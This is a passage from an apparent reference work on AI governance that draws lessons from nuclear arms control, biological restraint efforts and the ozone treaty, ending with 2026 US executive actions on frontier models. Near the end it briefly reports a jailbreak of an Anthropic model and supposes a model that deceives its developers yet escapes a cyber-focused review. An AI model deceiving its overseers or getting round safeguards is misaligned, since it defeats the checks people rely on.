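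The public argument was mostly about the Security Council veto. Baruch refused to let a great power veto its own punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think the point was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power was war. TIME's *The Inflexibles* reported that even the friendly governments of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American rigidity, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown.

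On December 30, 1946, the commission adopted his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a dispatch reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote was not final, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

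### Whether a better plan could have worked

Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that rivals will take the same view of any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Hatz cites their study in a 2025 review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

But the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined: any of several causes might have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and their distrust of each other had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 American officials had given up hope of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme.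 Both countries continued their nuclear weapons programmes during the talks.

Soviet documents support this account. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* finds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, watched the talks carefully but did not necessarily think agreement possible or even desirable. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Molotov helped strengthen a disarmament resolution that the UN's First Committee adopted unanimously that December, two weeks before his government abstained on Baruch's report. Historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so nobody can be sure that Stalin would have refused a fairer offer. But he had sped up his bomb project after Hiroshima and had little reason to stop before it succeeded.

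Zaidi and Dafoe also take some encouragement from the episode. People in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, and a plan that would have looked absurd in 1944 became official policy in 1946. They think this happened because the weapon was spectacular, a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics, and the scientists had sudden prestige. Support from people who thought mainly about national power was possible, and perhaps necessary, but it was weak because many of them would accept control only on terms that kept the United States ahead.

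### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 started a second argument about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Edward Teller, Lawrence and the atomic energy commissioner Lewis Strauss wanted a crash programme. So did McMahon, who had sponsored the scientists' bill three years earlier.

The commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers led by Oppenheimer. The eight members who met that October all opposed a crash programme, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They argued that a bomb with no upper limit to its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians on a huge scale. They also thought the existing American stockpile would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen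 bomb first.

Six of them wanted the United States never to build a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon, a proposal that deserves more attention than it got. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from far away. The pledge therefore didn't require inspectors on Soviet soil, the kind of demand that had helped defeat Baruch's plan.

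The commissioners voted three to two against a crash programme, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. By Lilienthal's account, Truman's final meeting on the subject lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and his advisers said they could. On January 31, 1950, he announced that the work would go ahead, and he never proposed Fermi and Rabi's pledge to Moscow.

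The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. Supporters of Truman's decision to develop the bomb point out that Soviet physicists had begun work on one before he announced it. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Herbert York, who ran an American weapons laboratory in the 1950s, argued that the United States could have waited at very little risk, because it tested an atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons in the same month as its first hydrogen bomb and could have caught up quickly if Moscow had tested first. York's argument seems stronger. Even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, the United States would have risked little by proposing a mutual pledge not to test, and it could have detected a Soviet violation from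 radioactive debris in the air.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

The government held Oppenheimer's advice against him. In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon's committee in Congress, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges against him concerned his past links with communists, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

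A three-man board heard the case against Oppenheimer in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners then upheld the result, four to one. They based their decision on his associations and faults of character, including lies he had told security officers during the war, and not on the hydrogen bomb. In December 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled their decision, finding that the process had been unfair.

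The lies were real, so the hearing was more than a punishment for dissent. But other scientists could see that unwelcome advice might later count against them. If a government hears only from advisers who favour a weapon, it will find it harder to learn when limiting the weapon would serve it better.

### The treaties that partly worked

Limits on nuclear weapons came later and were much more modest than the plans of 1946. By then the number of warheads had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

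Fear of radioactive fallout made testing unpopular in the 1950s, and scientists such as Linus Pauling organised petitions against it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. France and China did not sign, and the two superpowers went on to explode more bombs underground than they had above ground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

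The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Five countries kept theirs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while the others agreed not to acquire any and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy had worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty is as unequal as anything Baruch proposed, and countries without the bomb have complained about it ever since, but most of them preferred it to having nuclear-armed neighbours. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that both would gain by keeping the bomb from spreading.

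The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a clear case of the United States and the Soviet Union giving up a capability for their common security. Both governments had wanted a defence against missiles, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that he could not see why anyone would object to defending people. American officials and many physicists argued that a defence would encourage the other side to build more missiles to get through it, and might tempt its owner to strike first. The Soviet government came to agree, and the treaty limited each country to two small defensive sites, and later to one. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

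These agreements required much less trust than the plans of 1946. Seismographs, satellites and air samples could detect most violations from outside, and neither superpower had to give up the weapons it relied on. The two remained rivals throughout, so rivalry evidently does not rule out agreement, though it may rule out agreements that require one side to disarm first.

### Why the national view usually won

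Nathan Sears, whose idea of existential security appears at the start of this reference, tried to explain such outcomes in his doctoral dissertation. He studied three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In each he found two rival accounts of what needed protecting, humanity or the nation. Macrosecuritisation, in which humanity is the thing to protect, can succeed if the great powers agree that humanity comes first. It fails when they fear each other more than they fear the shared threat. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the dissertation's abstract.

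Sears named three conditions that decide which account prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power is
- how strong the competing groups at home are, and what they want
- what political leaders believe about the threat

Three conditions worked against international control of nuclear weapons in 1946. The American monopoly was new and temporary, so each side expected the balance of power to shift. The scientists had public support, but the military and its allies had more influence on foreign policy. Truman was never fully convinced that the bomb required giving up sovereignty. In his speech, Baruch spoke of saving the world while offering terms that protected the American lead, which shows how easily concerns for global security and national advantage mix. By 1972 the balance was much steadier, which fits Sears's theory well.

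The evidence supports Sears's theory as a tendency rather than a rule. He defined failure as a response too small to reduce or neutralise the danger, which makes it hard to separate the cause from the result, because a government that acts mainly for national reasons might still make the world safer, as the missile-defence treaty did. He also studied only a few cases in detail, and one of them, AI, is still unfolding. In others that he examined more briefly, including the ozone layer and nuclear winter, efforts to protect humanity were at least partly successful.

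Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain the failure of the 1940s differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that policymakers who take a world of sovereign states for granted come to see global dangers as permanent features of it, and so see no need for emergency action. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) makes the related argument that the strategic culture of rival great powers has shaped how people talk about national security. In his account, this gave deterrence an intellectual justification and obscured the case for protecting humanity as a whole.

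### How nuclear weapons became hard to give up

Matthew Rendall, lead author on the October 2026 paper about the three risks of a race, asks why nuclear weapons still exist. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026), published in January 2026, builds on Sears's work to explain how governments adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot get rid of it.

His first reason is the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that stage people do not yet agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances depend on it. According to Rendall's own summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control, and Stalin apparently never considered the idea. In a similar theory about regulating technology in general,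 Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that uncertainty and unequal capabilities prevent strong agreements at the beginning, and that lock-in limits what countries can agree on later.

Rendall's second reason concerns the risk of major war, which many people believe nuclear weapons reduce, even though they would make such a war far worse. The table uses invented numbers to show why each generation might accept this tradeoff.

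| | Chance of major war each year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths per year | Chance of war within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without nuclear weapons | 2% | 50 million | 1 million | 18% |
| With nuclear weapons | 0.2% | 2 billion | 4 million | 2% |

In this example, nuclear weapons kill four times as many people on average, yet a leader with ten years in office is one-ninth as likely to face a major war. The next leader has the same incentive, and after about 350 years the chance of a nuclear war reaches 50%. Rendall calls this a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which rare disasters get too little attention and later generations bear much of the risk.

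Rendall does not think the public calculates so coldly. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a distant threat they could do nothing about, while unemployment and inflation were immediate concerns. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) had already warned that governments could keep putting the problem off until war broke out.

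Rendall thinks AI could follow the same path, though he is less sure. Most people who worry about superintelligence expect one dangerous transition, after which humanity is either safe or not. But if alignment requires a long series of repairs and can later fail, the risk in any one year might look acceptable. He borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark, earning five times as much on each rung, although the top rung will kill everyone and nobody knows where it is. His argument about lock-in already fits AI fairly well, because so much of the stock market depends on continued growth. His argument about rare disasters fits less well, because people who expect loss of control within a few years are not describing a burden on distant generations.

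### Where the comparison with AI fits

Policymakers compare AI with nuclear weapons because both came out of scientific breakthroughs, can bring benefits as well as harm, and matter to rival great powers. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because history shows what is unlikely to work and makes ambitious plans easier to discuss. For that reason, several modern AI proposals borrow from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan.

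Of the lessons from nuclear weapons, the history of secrecy may apply best to AI. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past even the security at Los Alamos. Ord concludes that rivals would stay close behind the first developer of powerful AI, so if that developer had put off safety work until the end, it would have very little time to do it. His conclusion casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's plan to build a two-year lead and use some of it for safety.

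The comparison with AI is weaker on who builds the technology. Governments owned the bomb programmes, so a president could start or stop one by order. Frontier AI is built by companies that use investors' money and sell to the public. A government can regulate these companies, as Congress regulated atomic energy in 1946, but Congress did not then face a nuclear industry that had a billion customers and could oppose the law.

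AI is also useful for nearly everything, so an authority that took over the world's data centres would control a large part of the economy. The UN could have taken over the world's uranium mines without much disruption, because few people needed uranium. Once a country has enough warheads to retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, which helped make the missile-defence treaty possible. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage, so a country that is behind may never feel it has enough.

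AI systems are also harder to count than nuclear weapons, because satellites could photograph missile silos, but software is easy to hide and copy. Hatz reports that the researcher Mauricio Baker is fairly hopeful. He thinks inspectors could make the problem as manageable as those nuclear treaties have handled by focusing on advanced chips. However, chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and counting the chips that trained a model can't contain it once somebody has stolen or published it.

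The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that AI itself might be the danger. A bomb has no goals and does not act against the country that made it, so in 1945 American officials could reasonably think their country safer with a monopoly than without one. Zaidi and Dafoe note that accidents with nuclear weapons are probably easier to manage than accidents with AI, because a bomb does not learn or adapt. A country that might lose control of the AI it builds has a selfish reason to accept limits, a reason Truman did not have. But leaders have to believe in the danger first, and no event has shown them what losing control of AI could do in the way Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do.

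In 1942, Manhattan Project physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the people who set it off. His colleagues calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and they were confident enough to test the bomb. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

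## How similar divisions ended in biology and other technologies

In the 1970s, some biologists feared that their experiments might cause an epidemic, and they could not rule it out by calculation. They paused the experiments, agreed on precautions and resumed, and no epidemic followed. Scientists and governments have since disagreed about whether to hold back several other technologies. Restraint has mostly lasted where it required little sacrifice, and it has been weakest where nobody could check whether others were complying.

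### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor was alarmed and contacted Berg. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Berg at first saw no real danger in the experiment, but Mertz gave it up.

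In July 1974, after other researchers had put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter. They asked scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria new kinds of resistance and to stop joining animal-virus genes to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody complied.

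About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work should resume under precautions that matched the risk, from lab coats for the safest experiments to air locks and showers for the most dangerous. They said scientists should still put off a few experiments, such as cloning genes for toxins.

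*Trust in Science* explains that nobody could find out whether the new organisms were dangerous without making some. Amodei says much the same about studying powerful AI, but AI developers have nothing comparable to the biologists' solution, which was to use bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. For riskier experiments, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside.

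The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but the agency paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the rules.

The limits on recombinant DNA research worked less well once there were profits to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory kept working with the clones for weeks after discovering the breach, though it eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building an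 artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978.

In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. He thought the Asilomar process succeeded because the researchers raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition formed. He doubted that it would work for disputes involving economic self-interest or deep moral conflict. The main pause lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the one the Future of Life Institute requested for AI in 2023. But the scientists Berg had asked to pause had no customers yet and mostly depended on one funder.

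### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference, while states negotiated the treaty.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The U.S. State Department's official history describes this as a unilateral decision meant to prepare the way for treaties. The United States gave up little, because germs are slow and unpredictable weapons and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have been most useful to states that could not afford a nuclear one.

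The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and set up a secret weapons programme a year later, under a civilian drug and vaccine company. The company had about forty sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, but documents published by the National Security Archive show that American analysts suspected an accidental release of spores but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence to Western leaders in January 1992.

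The military value of the Soviet biological weapons programme is still unclear. An account from the Federation of American Scientists describes germs stockpiled for long-range missiles, with cooling systems to protect them on the way down. But *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the federation's discussion of a later 900-page study, reports that Soviet engineers never finished or tested the missile system. The study could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

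This history supports Aschenbrenner's warning that a rival may sign a treaty and cheat. However, the United States kept its word for two decades and came to no harm, because it could deter an attack in other ways. It could therefore accept a treaty that nobody could verify. A government that expects a rival's secret superintelligence programme to defeat it completely will demand much better verification.

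### Making viruses more transmissible

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters said the research would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the altered viruses would escape or that somebody would copy the method.

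A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, then reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, began a voluntary pause that was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, with a special review for the riskiest projects.

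The two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, two critics of the research, estimated in 2014 that each year of work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, or one pandemic per 1,000 to 10,000 years of work. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause one less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on records of past accidents, while Fouchier lowered his to reflect his laboratory's extra precautions, vaccinated staff and other safeguards. Arguing about the value of the research could not have settled this disagreement about its risk, and the same is true of AI.

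The politics changed after Covid-19, when many people came to suspect that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Biden administration published broader rules in 2024. In May 2025, a day before they were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them. His order halted federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until the new policy was ready, and ended it for such work in China and other "countries of concern". It also called for a strategy on research without federal money, which the earlier rules had hardly covered. These limits have come and gone with American politics, and they have relied on a funder that cannot bind foreign governments or private investors.

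### Gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their children. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. Scientists in many countries condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

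Researchers disagreed about what should follow. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of the gene-editing method CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Others preferred strict standards that would eventually allow it. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov wanted to go ahead, but his government said it was too soon. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none expressly allowed them.

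In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) finds this case striking because countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though genetic changes could make them more competitive. But the benefit is small at present. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. Scientists also don't know how to edit traits such as intelligence, and a government that tried would wait twenty years for the results. Detection has been weak, since the world learned of He Jiankui's experiment largely because he wanted people to know.

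The restraint on editing human embryos may not last. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's backers included Sam Altman.

### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. Nobody can make one yet, but 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the natural predators of bacteria might be unable to eat it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that, without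 compelling evidence of safety, nobody create one and funders refuse to pay for the attempt.

Several of the signers had worked towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project. As with recombinant DNA, the researchers raised the alarm, but this time long before anyone could do the experiment.

Like the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the proposed ban on mirror bacteria is conditional and covers something that could endanger its own makers. But few people defend making mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The dispute is mostly about which earlier steps to forbid, such as building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. The restraint is untested because nobody has yet had to turn down a profitable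 product or watch a rival come close to making one.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Chemical companies resisted further limits, and so did Britain and France, whose producers had a large share of the export market. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

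Self-interest helped the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs, succeed. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the company was well placed to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 they received money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

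Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, wherever they come from. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again. The breach delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly.

### How researchers chose their cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint is more common than people think. His examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries began or considered, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas had collected about 160 possible cases of restraint by 2022, though he said that many needed much more investigation. Grace lists about ten kinds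 of technology, from vaccine trials to fracking, that she guesses have moved much more slowly because of worries about safety or ethics.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has studied a few cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for technologies that somebody could have profited from but did not pursue because they would harm others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching written work. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group had investigated by October 2023: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists CFCs, biological weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group had not examined.

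*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) found that people gave up a great deal of value in all three cases it studied. It estimates that geoengineering would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at about a thousandth of that in costs. Korzekwa says the main weakness of the evidence is that it's unclear who could have captured the value. A company that cooled the planet, for example, could not charge everyone who benefited.

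Searching for cases of restraint will turn some up, but it can't show how often restraint happens. Nobody has counted how many risky technologies people have seriously considered. Maas's 160 candidates would be half of them if the total were 320, and 1% if it were 16,000. He thinks the lists are probably too short, because abandoned plans leave few records while people remember famous weapons.

That is plausible, but other mistakes make restraint look more common than it is. A technology may have been abandoned because it was a poor one. *Paths Untaken* includes an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States launched them in 1963, and communications satellites then made more needles unnecessary. The essay also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, although the short range of batteries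 surely mattered too. Secret violations are harder to correct for. In 1985 a list of successes could easily have included the Soviet Union's renunciation of biological weapons, even though the Soviet program was continuing in secret.

In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding draws lessons for AI from the space race, the internet and in vitro fertilisation. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, objects that she uses only examples since the Second World War, mostly from the United States and Britain. Embryo research also shows that restraint can look solid because nobody has yet been able to break it. For decades scientists kept to a rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, but they did not know how to keep one alive that long. Two teams came close in 2016, and in 2021 the main international society of stem-cell researchers removed growing embryos past 14 days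 from its list of forbidden experiments. Britain still has the limit in law.

### Which conditions AI meets

| Case | Loss to those who held back | Means of pressure | Could outsiders check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few months of research | NIH funding | Partly | Pause held, then rules that the NIH relaxed |
| Biological weapons | Little for the United States | Diplomacy | No | United States stopped; Soviet Union cheated |
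| More transmissible viruses | Disputed | Government funding | Partly | Repeated pauses and restarts |
| Gene-edited children | Little so far | Criminal law | Poorly | One known breach, then wider bans |
| Mirror bacteria | Little | Funding | Untested | No one can make them yet |
| CFCs | Modest, with substitutes | Trade limits and aid | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |

AI fails the test of cost most clearly. DuPont could give up 2% of its revenue, but AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took years of work to make money, or when one institution controlled it. AI companies earn money from every new model, and several compete. A ban on superintelligence alone would cost less, since people could keep the AI they already have. Grace goes further and argues that an AI likely to destroy its maker is not worth building. She is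 right, but most developers who say they believe in the danger are still building AI.

Governments do have a good way to put pressure on AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a few factories make almost all the most advanced AI chips, a small number of large data centres hold most of those chips, and relatively few researchers can advance the field. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race, but the concentration of chip production is not in dispute.

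He expects this advantage to shrink. Each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. Two years later, developers could train an equally capable one in the same time on about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or about 28 at the fast rate. An inspector could still find a data centre with 11,000 chips, but 28 would fit in a small room.

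Copying is another problem. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop its spread, because people who copy it already know that it works and how to build it. The spread of AI is especially hard to stop. A leading open-weight model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett doubts that a country could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A ban on a dangerous AI model would therefore have to come before anyone trains it, just as scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had made them.

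Most of these agreements also survived violations. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, and CFC-11 emissions from China did limited damage before the authorities stopped them. Korzekwa warns that violations may be more dangerous with AI, because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. In that case, rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

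## How far the division has shaped law and policy

Governments have put few binding limits on frontier AI, but the people who want to race have not simply won. In June 2026, an American administration committed to winning the AI race set up a review of frontier models, and ten days later it forced two of the best models off the market. Policy has also responded to frightening incidents, commercial interests and public opinion, which sometimes explain it better than the disagreement over whether to race or to protect humanity.

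### An order to promote AI and to review it

Reviewing models before release gained support in Washington because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had proved very good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. According to LawAI, officials who had spent months dismissing such risks began to consider compulsory licences, like those the Food and Drug Administration grants for medicines.

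President Trump planned to sign an AI order on May 21 but called it off a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

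The order he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, was narrower. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by crediting American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Its third section sets up the review:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
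2. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
3. Developers and officials together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The section states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also omits most of the concerns of people who fear loss of control. For example, a model that deceived its developers but was bad at hacking would not be a covered model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. It warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum to speed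 up the use of AI in national security.

Fear of losing to China is the obvious reason the review is voluntary, but the law may have mattered too. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. The legal limit can't be the whole explanation, because the order Trump refused to sign in May was broader. An alarming model led to the order, but the race and, to a lesser extent, lobbyists kept it weak.

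### The export order against Anthropic

The government soon went further. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to shut the models off for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. As the company understood it, somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and the method was to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

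The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

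Neither side of the debate about racing would have recommended this order. Someone who wants America to win would be unlikely to switch off its best models, and someone who fears superintelligence would not care much about the nationality of its users. Fear of foreign hackers explains the order better, and so does the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had also turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The evidence that the quarrel influenced the order is circumstantial, but people were bound to suspect it because the government already disliked the company and did not explain the order.

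Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

### The July letter on open-weight models

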